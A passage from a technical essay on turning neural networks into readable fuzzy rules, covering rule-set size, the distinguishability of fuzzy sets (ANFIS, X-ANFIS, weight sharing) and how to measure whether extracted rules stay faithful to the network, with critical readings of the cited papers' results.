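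The chain is exact, and 460 rules are few compared with a million. But "total 7" is a sum of 20 contributions and has no everyday name, so the reader has to go back through 20 rules and 600 conditions to find out when it is large.

Producing rules that mention only the inputs requires merging the stages. The CRED algorithm, which Averkin and Yaryshev also describe, first learns a decision tree that predicts the output from the hidden units. It then learns further trees that express each split on a hidden unit in terms of the inputs, and substitutes the rules from these trees into the rules from the first.

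Substitution can bring back the exponential growth. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), if a unit receives values from $p$ units with $n$ rules each, there can be $n^p$ combinations. With 20 units and only 5 rules each, that is about 95 trillion. Many combinations can be discarded because they contradict themselves, for instance by requiring a temperature both above 30 and below 20. The algorithm in *NN2Rules* also works through the inputs in a fixed order, which speeds up the calculation, but neither step guarantees a short final list.

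### Pruning, selecting and merging

Pruning unnecessary connections and hidden units shortens all the translations. If pruning reduced the example network to 4 hidden units with 3 inputs each, the i-or translation would have 12 rules with 3 conditions each, and the all-permutations rule base would have 16 rules with 4 conditions each.

An algorithm by Setiono, summarised in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), goes further by replacing the continuous values of the hidden units with a few discrete levels, then explaining those levels in terms of the inputs. With few levels and few connections, the rule set is compact. A simple way to estimate its size, given in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, is to count the possible combinations of input values. For example, a unit with three yes-or-no inputs needs at most eight rules.

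The same work recommends that, as a last step after pruning, a person examine what each hidden unit combines and give it a name, as a doctor groups several symptoms into a syndrome. A good name would solve the problem of "total 7", but it is possible only if the unit happens to match something people can recognise. Pruning makes such a match more likely but cannot ensure it. The rules also describe the pruned network, which may differ from the original.

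Another option is to extract all the rules and then delete some. Huang and Xing, for example, keep only the dominant ones. In an additive system, deleting a rule removes its contribution from the sum, so a rule whose conclusion is 0.1 is safe to delete. If a rule's conclusion is 5 and it always fires at about 0.8, we can replace it with a constant of 4.

Merging similar rules needs more care. If two rules have almost the same if-part and conclude 3 and 2, a single rule that concludes 5 will give nearly the same output. If they conclude 3 and −3, the merged rule concludes 0, but the network may have relied on the small difference between their if-parts.

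### Two rules for a whole classifier

Mantas and colleagues reduced the count without changing the network. A classifier with one output and two classes needs only the sign of its output. They therefore passed the output through a very steep logistic curve, which is close to 1 for positive numbers and close to 0 for negative ones. The output is a sum with one term per hidden unit, so the i-or can split it into separate conditions:

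$$f\Big(k\big(b+\textstyle\sum_j v_j h_j\big)\Big)=f(kb)\ \text{i-or}\ f(k v_1 h_1)\ \text{i-or}\ \cdots\ \text{i-or}\ f(k v_m h_m).$$

Here $h_j$ is the value of hidden unit $j$, $b$ is the output bias and $k$ is the steepness. The 1997 translation applies the same operator one layer earlier, to the sum over inputs. The expression above becomes the if-part of a rule that concludes 1, and its negation becomes the if-part of a rule that concludes −1. A network with 20 hidden units produces two rules, each with 20 conditions plus the constant.

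The paper's proof of equivalence holds in the limit as $k$ grows without bound. Its examples use $k = 50$, where a network output of 0.01 gives an average conclusion of 0.24 instead of 1. The sign is still right, so a reader who picks the rule that fires more strongly always gets the network's class.

Each condition describes how similar the input is to one hidden unit's weight vector. In the XOR network, the inputs are 1 or −1, and the answer should be 1 when they differ. The rule for this answer requires the input to be similar to the second weight vector but not to the first, although the two vectors differ only in the bias component.

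The hidden units have output weights of −1 and 1, and the output bias is −0.5. When the two inputs are equal, the hidden units are both on or both off, so their contributions cancel and the total is about −0.5. When the inputs differ, the inputs cancel inside each hidden unit, so the bias component determines whether the unit is on. Only the second unit is on, and the total is about 0.5.

Mantas and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to conclude that the network outputs −1 except when one input is approximately the negative of the other. This is correct, but it came from inspecting the weight vectors and appears in neither rule. The example also shows the danger of merging hidden units with similar weights. If we had merged these two, their contributions would have cancelled for every input, and the network would always output −1.

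### Reading the weights of the diabetes network

Mantas and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden units to recognise diabetes from eight measurements in the Pima data set. It classified 80.21% of 192 test cases correctly. The bias makes "no diabetes" the default answer. Similarity to the first weight vector counts towards diabetes, and similarity to the second counts against it.

They interpret the vectors as prototypes. The diabetes prototype has large weights on glucose (12.8), body mass index (9.3) and a score for family history (5.8). The prototype for no diabetes has a weight of 6 on insulin and −22.6 on age, which they read as high insulin and low age. They call the result intuitively correct, and most of it is, but a doctor might question the insulin weight because high insulin often accompanies the insulin resistance that precedes type 2 diabetes.

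However, a weight vector is not a typical patient. Most of the second vector's length of 24.48 comes from its negative age component, but all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no patient can have a negative age. As a result, no patient's similarity to this "prototype" can exceed about 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match.

The thresholds in the rules do not mark the boundary between the classes either. From the published numbers, the network's output is

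$$1.975\,h_1-1.9\,h_2-0.5.$$

If the second unit is fully off, the output is positive when the similarity to the first vector is above about −0.05, but the rule's threshold is −0.2. If the second unit is fully on, the output is negative whatever the first unit's value.

Much of the difficulty has therefore moved into the weight vectors. To understand the two similarity rules, a reader needs two vectors of nine numbers each, including the biases. The 1997 translation would express the same 18 numbers as two rules, each with eight conditions and a constant. For the network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden units, the vectors contain 620 numbers.

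The similarity rules still let a reader work in a sensible order, first looking at what each hidden unit contributes and then at what it responds to. This is manageable with two hidden units and eight named measurements. But the short formula above gives the same overview, so it is hard to say how much the rules add.

### Prototypes that a reader can look at

A prototype is more useful if it is a real example. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) build fuzzy rules from such prototypes for images of the digestive tract. They use a pretrained vision model without changing its weights. The model divides each image into 196 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers.

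A clustering procedure groups the patches from normal and abnormal tissue separately and takes the centre of each group as a prototype. The system measures how similar a new patch is to each prototype and converts the similarity into a word such as "low", "medium" or "high". A rule can have conditions such as "similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high" and "similarity to normal prototype 1 is low". For each prototype, a doctor can look at the closest real patch from the training images.

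In one example, these two conditions lead to the conclusion "abnormal" with a margin of 0.4701, which is the evidence for abnormal tissue minus the evidence for normal tissue, on a scale from −1 to 1. The margin shows how close the decision was, which a class label alone does not.

For a set of capsule endoscopy images, the method produced 35 rules, 17 for normal tissue and 18 for abnormal tissue, with at most six conditions each. The number stays low because the method creates rules only for patterns that occur in the training patches, keeps the few strongest conditions for each class, and removes duplicates.

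The length of the rules no longer depends on the number of prototypes. When Vasilakakis and Iakovidis raised that number from 5 to 15 per class, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.778 to 0.847. The AUC is the chance that the system ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. But 15 prototypes per class give a reader 30 pictures to learn, so some of the complexity has moved from the rules to the terms they use. Pictures are surely easier to learn than weight vectors, but they do not show whether a new patch resembles a prototype in colour, texture or something else.

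The loss in accuracy depends on the vision model. With a model pretrained on digestive images, the rules reached an AUC of 0.80 on the capsule images, compared with 0.83 for a support vector machine using the same features. With a model pretrained on everyday photographs, the gap was larger, at 0.77 to 0.78 against 0.84. With the same model, the rules scored 0.63 to 0.64 on a measure of overlap when outlining polyps, compared with 0.71 to 0.72. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis describe the loss as not significant, which is fair only for the model pretrained on digestive images.

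The extracted rules exactly reproduce the decisions of the rule-based classifier. That classifier is a new layer on top of the vision model, so the rules do not explain how the model computes its 384 numbers.

A small rule base also makes some new checks possible. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis applied their rules to artificial polyp images made by StyleGAN, an image generator. Abnormal prototype 6 was the closest abnormal prototype for 10% of the patches in real polyp images, but for practically none in the artificial ones. This suggests that the generator fails to produce a specific kind of tissue, a gap that would be very hard to find in a list of a million rules.

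### Learning a small rule base from data

When there is no existing network to explain, we can learn a few fuzzy rules directly from the data. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues do this with a fuzzy decision tree. They divide each input into "low", "medium" and "high" before training. The algorithm then repeatedly adds the condition that best separates the classes, until the improvement becomes too small. Each path through the tree is a rule, and no input can appear twice in the same rule.

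They compared the trees with other methods on ten data sets. One was the Fuzzy Rule Reasoner, an earlier method of theirs that learns fuzzy rules by gradient descent, as neural networks do. CART, like C4.5, is a standard algorithm for crisp trees. The averages were:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 10.40 | 2.28 | 76.92% |
| Fuzzy Rule Reasoner | 13.77 | 1.94 | 81.11% |
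| CART | 39.75 | 5.75 | 81.77% |
| C4.5 | 131.92 | 8.10 | 83.57% |

Adjusting the fuzzy sets to the data before growing the tree raised the tree's accuracy to 79.67%. The Fuzzy Rule Reasoner came within a percentage point of CART's accuracy with about a third as many rules, so a small rule base can be nearly as accurate as a larger one.

Fuzzy sets account for only part of the difference in size. The fuzzy trees had a strict limit on the number of rules, while the crisp trees had only light pruning or a generous limit on depth. A comparison with crisp trees restricted to ten rules would be more informative.

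Averages also hide cases where the small trees learned very little. In the Pima data, 500 of the 768 people do not have diabetes, so always answering "no diabetes" is correct in 65.10% of cases. The fuzzy tree's accuracy was also 65.10%. On a heart disease data set, its accuracy was 65.37%, again equal to the share of the more common class. Adjusting the fuzzy sets changed neither result. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues suggest that the original sets already suited these data, but the trees more likely found no useful rules.

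Even with adjusted fuzzy sets, the fuzzy trees were much less accurate than CART on the two data sets with the most classes. On the one with seven types of animal, the fuzzy tree classified 77.24% of cases correctly, compared with 95.05% for CART. With ten rules, the tree had fewer than two per type. Average accuracy across all the data sets rose as the number of rules allowed increased from 5 to 15, but it was lower at 30 than at 15.

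Fuzzy trees can also explain an existing network if they are trained on its outputs instead of the original labels. Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec developed such a method, FUZZYTREPAN, in *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks*. It extends Craven and Shavlik's tree extraction to fuzzy conditions and generates additional examples for the network to classify.

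## Why do the words stop fitting the fuzzy sets?

On the grower's chart, the curves for "medium" and "high" temperature peak at 27.4 and 27.9 degrees. A person would have put them further apart, perhaps at 22 and 30. Training moved the peaks, because an algorithm that adjusts a network's weights can adjust the centres and widths of fuzzy sets in the same way.

The words can stop fitting the fuzzy sets in the radial basis function networks that Jang and Sun proved equivalent to fuzzy systems, since their hidden units are bell-shaped curves. It also happens in ANFIS (adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system), which Jang introduced in 1993. ANFIS arranges the calculations of a set of TSK rules as a network, then fits the rules' conclusions by least squares and tunes the fuzzy sets by gradient descent, which changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the error.

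### How training moves a curve

A Gaussian set with centre $c$ and width $\sigma$ gives the value $x$ the degree

$$\mu(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{with} \qquad \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial c} = \mu(x)\,\frac{x-c}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose "high" has its centre at 30 degrees and a width of 4. A reading of 26 degrees then has a membership of 0.61 in "high", and moving the centre down by one degree would raise that by about 0.15. If the rules for "high" need to fire more strongly at 26 degrees to give the right amount of water, training moves the centre down. The formula has no term for the other sets on the same input, so "high" can move all the way onto "medium".

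Overlap can even improve the fit. If two rules in an additive system use sets centred at 27.4 and 27.9 degrees, both with a width of 4, and conclude −40 and 40, their contributions mostly cancel. This leaves a gentle wave that subtracts about 3 litres near 24 degrees and adds about 3 litres near 32. The wave may be exactly the correction required, and neither rule could produce it alone. But a reader would see one rule for medium temperatures and another for high temperatures, with opposite effects, although a temperature's degrees of membership in the two sets never differ by more than 0.08.

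### Measuring the overlap

Distinguishability is the property that lets neighbouring sets carry different words, and researchers measure it in several ways. One measure, which Khaled and colleagues trace to work by Jin, treats the centre and width of each set as a point and takes the distance between the points:

$$D = \sqrt{(c_1 - c_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}.$$

A larger distance is supposed to mean that the sets are easier to tell apart. We can rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 so that inputs are comparable. The grower's temperatures span 25 degrees, so "medium" and "high", which are 0.5 degrees apart, are 0.5 / 25 = 0.02 apart after rescaling.

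The Jaccard index measures the similarity of two fuzzy sets by dividing the area that lies under both curves by the area that lies under at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that do not overlap. Possibility is the highest degree to which any single value belongs to both sets. For both measures, lower values mean the sets are easier to tell apart. In *Distinguishability quantification of fuzzy sets*, Mencar, Castellano and Fanelli (2007) note that similarity measures have sound theoretical properties but usually take a lot of computation, while possibility is quick to calculate. They show that under mild conditions, procedures that reduce possibility also reduce similarity.

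The measures can disagree badly. The second pair in this table is a narrow set almost entirely inside a wide one:

| Measure | Centres 27.4 and 27.9, both widths 4 | Centres 22.5 and 23.75, widths 1.25 and 13.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, on the rescaled range | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Possibility | 0.998 | 0.997 |

All three measures correctly reject the first pair. For the second, the distance and the Jaccard index suggest good separation, although a temperature of 22.5 degrees belongs almost completely to both sets. If the grower called the narrow set "medium" and the wide one "high", a reading of 10 degrees, the coldest in the data, would have a membership of 0.61 in "high". McCulloch, Wagner and Aickelin warn that a single measure can mislead by giving two different pairs of sets the same value, and they propose combining several measures into one.

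### Equal outputs, unequal meanings

In their 2003 paper, *Extracting Interpretable Fuzzy Rules from RBF Networks*, Jin and Sendhoff accept that a radial basis function network and a fuzzy system can compute the same function. They argue that a fuzzy system is distinct because a person can interpret it, and the equivalence proof doesn't cover interpretability.

They set conditions that a readable rule base has to meet:

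- The fuzzy sets on each input cover its whole range, are easy to tell apart, and are few in number.
- The rules do not contradict each other or what people already know about the subject.
- There are few rules, and each has few conditions.

Narrower fuzzy sets are easier to distinguish, but if they are too narrow they leave values that no word describes. Researchers call the requirement to avoid such gaps coverage or completeness. In *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, Hostetter and Chi (2025) require that every value likely to occur belong to at least one set to a degree above a threshold ε.

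The training method adds a new set when a value fails this test. It waits before adding one, because adding sets too quickly can make the rules switch back and forth between them. The new set restores coverage automatically, but it is only a curve, and a person still has to find a word for it. If it falls between "medium" and "high", there may be no natural word left.

The idea of restricting the curves during training is older than Jin and Sendhoff's paper. Lotfi, Andersen and Tsoi had already taken up the problem in *Interpretation preservation of adaptive fuzzy inference systems* (1996). In *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (1999), De Oliveira listed properties that membership functions should have and turned them into mathematical constraints that backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, could take into account. *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling*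 (1999) explains that constraints are needed because unconstrained backpropagation cannot guarantee sets that people can interpret as words.

In the form that Khaled and colleagues describe, the training objective becomes

$$\bar J = J + K_1 J_1 + K_2 J_2,$$

where $J$ is the prediction error and $J_1$ and $J_2$ measure how far the sets violate coverage and distinguishability. Someone has to choose $K_1$ and $K_2$. If they are too small, the sets still drift together, and if they are too large, the system neglects its predictions.

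### Making several rules share one set

Each hidden unit of a radial basis function network has its own curve on every input, so five units give five fuzzy sets for temperature, even if three words would be enough. Jin and Sendhoff's method, weight sharing, pushes similar curves together until they can share a word.

Suppose the five temperature sets have centres at 13, 14.5, 21, 27.4 and 27.9 degrees. Their widths are all 4, except for the second, which is 4.5. The algorithm then works as follows:

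1. Choose a threshold distance for the input, here 3 degrees, and sort its sets by their centres.
2. Start a group with the lowest set, which serves as the reference for that group.
3. Measure the distance $D$ from the next set to the reference. If it is below the threshold, add the set to the group. Otherwise, start a new group with this set as its reference.
4. Once every set has a group, continue training with a penalty that pulls each set towards the average centre and width of its group.
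5. When the sets in a group are close enough, replace them with one shared set and give it a word.

The second set is 1.6 degrees from the first, so they form a group. The third is 8 degrees from the first, so it starts a new group. The fourth is 6.4 degrees from the third, so it starts another, which the fifth joins. The three shared sets have centres near 13.75, 21 and 27.65 degrees, and the grower can call them "low", "medium" and "high".

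For a group $G$ with average centre $\bar c_G$ and average width $\bar\sigma_G$, the training objective has the form

$$J = E + \alpha \sum_G \sum_{A \in G} \Big[(c_A - \bar c_G)^2 + (\sigma_A - \bar\sigma_G)^2\Big],$$

where $E$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. We could skip the penalty and simply average the sets after training, but then the output would change abruptly. With the penalty, the conclusions and the other inputs' sets have time to adjust.

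The threshold determines how many words remain. At 7 degrees, the sets at 21, 27.4 and 27.9 would fall into one group, leaving the grower with two words. The threshold makes the choice between precision and readability explicit, which is an advantage over a penalty whose two weights have no obvious meaning.

Sharing fuzzy sets across rules also fixes the defect that Andersen and colleagues found in the equivalence theorem, because "hot" no longer has a different definition in every rule. But a shared set can still be a poor definition. In this example, "high" peaks at 27.65 degrees and then falls, so the hottest reading, 35 degrees, has a membership of only 0.18 in "high". A grower would expect the curve to rise to 1 and stay there.

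### What sharing costs

Making rules share fuzzy sets limits what the network can compute. The two rules with sets centred on 27.4 and 27.9 degrees and conclusions of −40 and 40 produced a wave of about 3 litres in each direction. If both rules use one set centred on 27.65 degrees, their contributions cancel at every temperature and the wave disappears. Further training can compensate only by adjusting the conclusions and the remaining sets.

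How much this reduces accuracy depends on how noisy the data are. If there is little noise, a flexible network can use every small adjustment of its curves to improve its predictions, so losing those adjustments should raise the error. If the data are noisy, many of the adjustments would only have fitted the noise, so sharing may reduce accuracy very little.

Sharing fuzzy sets between rules reduces the number of rules only if some end up with identical if-parts. Otherwise, a network with 11 inputs and 27 hidden units still gives 27 rules, with up to 297 conditions. The rules still conclude with numbers, so sharing only clarifies the words in the if-parts. This helps a reader who wants to know what the network does when one input is "high", because the word now refers to the same curve wherever it occurs.

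### Taking turns between accuracy and separation

Khaled and colleagues' 2026 system, X-ANFIS, also changes the sets during training, but it does not add a penalty to the error. It alternates between the two goals. A clustering procedure chooses the initial sets, and each round of training then has three steps:

1. With the fuzzy sets held fixed, fit the numeric conclusions by least squares, with a small penalty on large values.
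2. With the conclusions held fixed, move the centres and widths of the sets one step in the direction that reduces the prediction error.
3. For each pair of neighbouring sets, move the centres one step towards a target distance $D$ of 0.5. This step leaves the widths alone, since otherwise training could reach the target by changing the widths at the expense of coverage.

Training stops when the error on separate validation data no longer improves.

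The third step would quickly separate "medium" and "high" on the grower's chart, which lie at 0.696 and 0.716 on the rescaled range. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Khaled and colleagues used, one step moves each centre by 0.048, or 1.2 degrees, so the peaks move from 27.4 and 27.9 to 26.2 and 29.1 degrees. The next accuracy step may pull them together again, and the step after that pushes them apart.

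X-ANFIS also replaces the Gaussian curve with the Cauchy curve,

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{x-c}{\gamma}\right)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ plays the role of the width. Narrow sets are easier to tell apart, so it would make sense to start training with small widths. In a test with 30 rules on data from a power plant, Gaussian systems failed when the initial width was 0.0625 or less. Their $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a system that always predicts the average, fell to nearly −4. The Cauchy systems stayed at about 0.94 for every initial width.

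The failure more likely happened because the rules stopped firing than for the reason Khaled and colleagues give. If each of the plant's four inputs is four widths from the centre of its set, a Gaussian rule fires at about $10^{-14}$, compared with about $10^{-5}$ for a Cauchy rule. The reported errors also fit this explanation, because they are almost exactly what a system would get if it gave the same output for every input. Khaled and colleagues attribute the failure to the factor $1/\sigma^3$ in the gradient for the width, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. But the gradient also contains the degree of membership, which shrinks much faster for any value away from the centre.

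The long tails of Cauchy sets make the rules harder to read. A value four widths from the centre still belongs to such a set to degree 0.06, so every word remains slightly true of every temperature.

### Results on nine data sets

Khaled and colleagues trained 5,032 models, mostly on nine regression data sets with 308 to 35,040 examples each. The number sounds like very strong evidence for X-ANFIS, but 5,000 of these models belong to a comparison method that adds a separation penalty to the error, with 500 different weights for each task. Only ten are X-ANFIS models. In the main experiment each model had five rules, with these results:

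| Data set | ANFIS $R^2$ | X-ANFIS $R^2$ | ANFIS distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Bike rentals by day | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Bike rentals by hour | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Power plant | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
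| Steel industry energy | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the average distance between neighbouring sets. It never exceeded 0.16 for ordinary ANFIS, while X-ANFIS reached 0.50 on all nine data sets. X-ANFIS's accuracy was usually within 0.02 of ordinary ANFIS's. Airfoil noise is the clear exception, where the confidence intervals do not overlap (0.53 to 0.58 for ANFIS and 0.33 to 0.51 for X-ANFIS). Separating the sets can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, but someone has to check this for each new problem.

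The penalty method did much worse. On the power plant data, its average distance exceeded 0.25 only when $R^2$ fell below 0.8. Khaled and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of weighted sums. Suppose one model scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for separation, a second scores 4 for both, and a third scores 0 for accuracy and 10 for separation. Neither the first nor the third beats the second on both goals, but one of them always has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights.

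That argument is correct in general but doesn't seem to fit these results. X-ANFIS had an $R^2$ of 0.92 on the power plant data and reached the target distance, while the best penalty model had an $R^2$ of 0.84. The X-ANFIS solution would therefore score better on a weighted sum of error and separation, whatever the weight. The penalty method didn't find a solution that good, so the problem was probably in its search. Alternating the steps may still be the better way to search, and it removes the need to choose a weight, though you still have to choose a target.

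### Why separated sets can still be meaningless

The target distance of 0.5 is hard to reach with five sets. Khaled and colleagues keep the centres between 0 and 1, so the four gaps between neighbouring centres add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.25. If all the widths were equal, the average distance between neighbouring sets would also be at most 0.25. To reach 0.5 with a gap of 0.25, neighbouring sets would have to differ in width by 0.43, almost half the input range.

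So a high score may come from narrow sets beside very wide ones, like the second pair in the earlier table. With equal widths, a distance of 0.5 fits exactly three sets, centred at the bottom, middle and top of the range. For the grower, these centres would be 10, 22.5 and 35 degrees, which are reasonable values for "low", "medium" and "high". The same team used a similar threshold, above about 0.4, in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026), which also limits equally wide sets to three.

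Khaled and colleagues' own comparison is further evidence that the score can fail to detect sets that bunch together or leave gaps. They trained systems with ten rules on the power plant data and chose a penalty model whose average distance matched that of X-ANFIS, at about 0.50. The X-ANFIS sets were spread almost evenly over the range. In the penalty model, some centres had collapsed together near 0.2 and 0.4, and other parts of the range had no suitable set.

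Even perfectly spaced sets may not match the words people would use. The distance between the sets stays the same if we exchange two labels, or if "high" begins at a temperature that every grower would call mild. De Oliveira hoped that constraints would remove the subjective task of interpreting membership functions. Constraints can rule out curves that no word would fit, but they can't determine whether "high" is the right word for a given curve. Somebody who knows greenhouses has to look at the chart to decide that.

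The scheme failed when Khaled and colleagues tried 50 rules. X-ANFIS gives each rule its own fuzzy set on every input, so 50 rules mean 50 sets for temperature, with centres on average no more than 0.02 apart. Keeping the sets distinguishable meant giving up either coverage or sensible meanings. The number of inputs did not cause this problem, since the scheme worked with five rules on the superconductivity data, which have 81 inputs.

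The grower would reach the same limit well before 50, because nobody has 50 words for temperature. Weight sharing avoids this by letting many rules use the same few sets. Combining the two methods would be natural, first grouping the sets and then keeping the groups apart. However, a shared set fits each rule less closely than its own set would.

### Leaving the curves alone

The simplest way to keep the words fitting the fuzzy sets is to leave the sets unchanged during training. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) do this in their Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner, described in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent determines which words go into which rules, but the curves for "low", "medium" and "high" are set from the data before training and stay fixed. They note that gradient descent could easily tune the curves too, but with no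 guarantee that small values would still belong more to "low" than to "high".

Their curves are trapezoids, which have straight sides and a flat top and, unlike Gaussian curves, reach exactly 0. The corners come from percentiles of the data. "Low" is fully true for the smallest fifth of the values and false from the 40th percentile upwards. "Medium" lies between the 20th and 60th percentiles, and "high" rises from the 40th to become fully true at the 60th. The printed formula also ends "high" at the 80th percentile. This is presumably a slip, but anyone who copied it would leave the largest fifth of the values without a word.

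In an appendix experiment by Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, three fixed words per input preserved, on average, the information a neural network needed. An ordinary network trained on the degrees of membership classified 83.32% of cases correctly on average across 40 data sets, compared with 82.84% for the same type of network trained on the original measurements. The compact rules scored 76.90%. Most of the loss in accuracy must therefore have come from using a small number of short rules, although the researchers believe that their fixed sets reduced the rules' accuracy.

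Despite the average, the network with fixed words did worse on some data sets. On the banana data set, which has only two inputs, it reached 81.53%, compared with 89.04% for a standard decision tree that could place its own thresholds. With so few inputs, the exact position of a boundary matters more because other measurements can't make up for a coarse description.

Percentiles also make a word's meaning depend on the sample. If 60% of the grower's readings come from cool nights and lie below 19 degrees, a reading of 19 degrees counts as fully "high". The grower would do better to draw the temperature curves by hand and use percentiles only for measurements without familiar words.

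## Do readable rules still describe the network?

Drawing the temperature curves by hand, merging fuzzy sets, rounding conclusions to words and deleting weak rules all make the rules easier to read, but they also change what the rules compute. An exact translation matches the network by construction. Once a grower has simplified it, the only way to tell how closely it still matches the network is to compare the two.

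### Measuring fidelity

For classifiers, Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines fidelity and accuracy over a set of test cases:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P\big(f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P\big(f_R(x) \neq h(x)\big),$$

where $f_R$ is the rules' answer, $f_N$ is the network's and $h$ is the right one. The two are easy to confuse. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports rules with an accuracy of 94%, extracted from a network with an accuracy of 96.3%, and treats the rules' accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. But these figures only place the fidelity somewhere between 90.3%, if the rules and the network never err on the same case, and 97.7%, if the rules repeat all the network's mistakes.

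A rule can also have high fidelity and reveal almost nothing about the network. If a network decides to water the bed on 95% of days, the rule "always water" agrees with it 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so this rule scores 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that imitate large pretrained networks, requires a kappa of at least 0.8. It also requires that a rule's probabilities correlate closely with the network's, that its accuracy be similar, and that it pass a test that disturbs the network to expose rules that match it only in its normal state.

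For numeric outputs, a common measure of fidelity is $R^2$, calculated against the network's outputs instead of the right answers. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) used it to measure how well linear models imitate networks.

### Inputs outside the test data

Suppose the rules agree with the network on all 300 days of a test set. The true rate of disagreement could still be 1%, because at that rate the rules would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 300 days. This estimate holds only for days that resemble the test days.

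The grower's temperature data stop at 35 degrees, where "high" reaches full membership. Rules that use this term therefore give the same amount of water at 42 degrees as at 35. But at 35 percent moisture, the small greenhouse network's output rises from 3.9 litres at 35 degrees to 5.4 litres at 42. Comparing the rules with the network on the grower's data would not reveal this difference, although the grower would most want to know what the network will do during a heatwave.

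*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) measures fidelity on both the training data and data with a shifted distribution, then reports the percentage drop. This is a better test than measuring fidelity on the training data alone, but someone still has to guess which shifts will occur.

A single average also doesn't show where in the data the rules fail. *NN2Rules* produces complete rule lists that always agree with the network. When the lists are cut short, the first few rules preserve most of the agreement, so the average may look good even if the short list handles unusual cases badly. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, instead give every rule in an extracted tree its own probability interval for fidelity, so a reader can see which rules imitate the network well. A wide interval means the estimate is uncertain.

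### The same answers for different reasons

Perreault and colleagues, in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, trained networks to recognise whether X had won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. One network learned the eight rules that any player would give, one for each row, column and diagonal filled with X's. Another was just as accurate and learned the same rules for rows and columns, but its rule for each diagonal was that X has won if the diagonal has no O on it.

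This odd rule works for finished games because every winning line crosses both diagonals. If a diagonal has no O, then O cannot have won. The game cannot be a draw either, because a drawn board is full and the diagonal would hold three X's. So X must have won. However, the rule also gives X as the winner on an empty board. We cannot distinguish the two sets of rules by testing them on finished games, however many we use.

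*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that correlated inputs create the same ambiguity. Bright days in a greenhouse are usually hot, so rules about light could agree closely with a network that relies on temperature, but they would stop agreeing once the grower put up shading.

The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that race was important in the linear model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that this does not show race was important in COMPAS, since two models can make almost identical predictions from completely different features.

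The gap between matching a model's predictions and matching what influenced them can be large. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether researchers can use an open language model to explain a closed one's answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, agreement between the two models' predictions scored 0.719, but agreement on which words had influenced those predictions scored only 0.168.

To detect such differences, *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) requires rules to make the same decisions as the model, use the same features and rank them in the same order of importance. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between predictions "external fidelity" and agreement between decision processes "internal fidelity". Comparing features would probably expose the rules about light, but it could easily miss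 the odd tic-tac-toe rules, which use the same squares as the ordinary ones.

### Explaining the network or solving the task

Zhou mainly argues that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a network makes the right decision about watering on 180 of 200 test days, and a rule base agrees with it on 190. If all ten disagreements fall on days when the network is wrong, the rules are right on 190 days. If they all fall on days when it is right, the rules are right on only 170. Raising the fidelity to 100% would make the rules right on 180 days in either case, which is ten fewer than before in the first case and ten more in the second.

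Zhou found that one configuration of an earlier algorithm gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. Several other researchers found that extracted rules predicted new cases better than the network did, so making those rules more faithful to the network would have made them less accurate.

Whether rules should be judged by their fidelity to the network or by their accuracy depends on what they are for. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks from rule extraction *for* neural networks. In the first, the network is only a tool for finding an accurate, readable model, so fidelity doesn't matter. The second is meant to explain the network, so the rules should reproduce its mistakes rather than correct them, and their accuracy doesn't matter.

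Zhou considers the first aim the main one. That made sense when a readable model could replace the network, but it does not help a grower who is accountable for a network already in use. The network's error rate also limits the conflict. If the network is 99% accurate, rules could correct every mistake and still have a fidelity of 99%.

Rules with high fidelity to a network may not preserve what makes it useful. Eshbaugh found models that imitated a network closely but lost its advantage over simpler methods. Some predicted worse than linear models fitted directly to the data. This can happen if most of the variation in the network's output is easy to imitate and its advantage comes from the small remainder.

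### Can an unfaithful explanation help?

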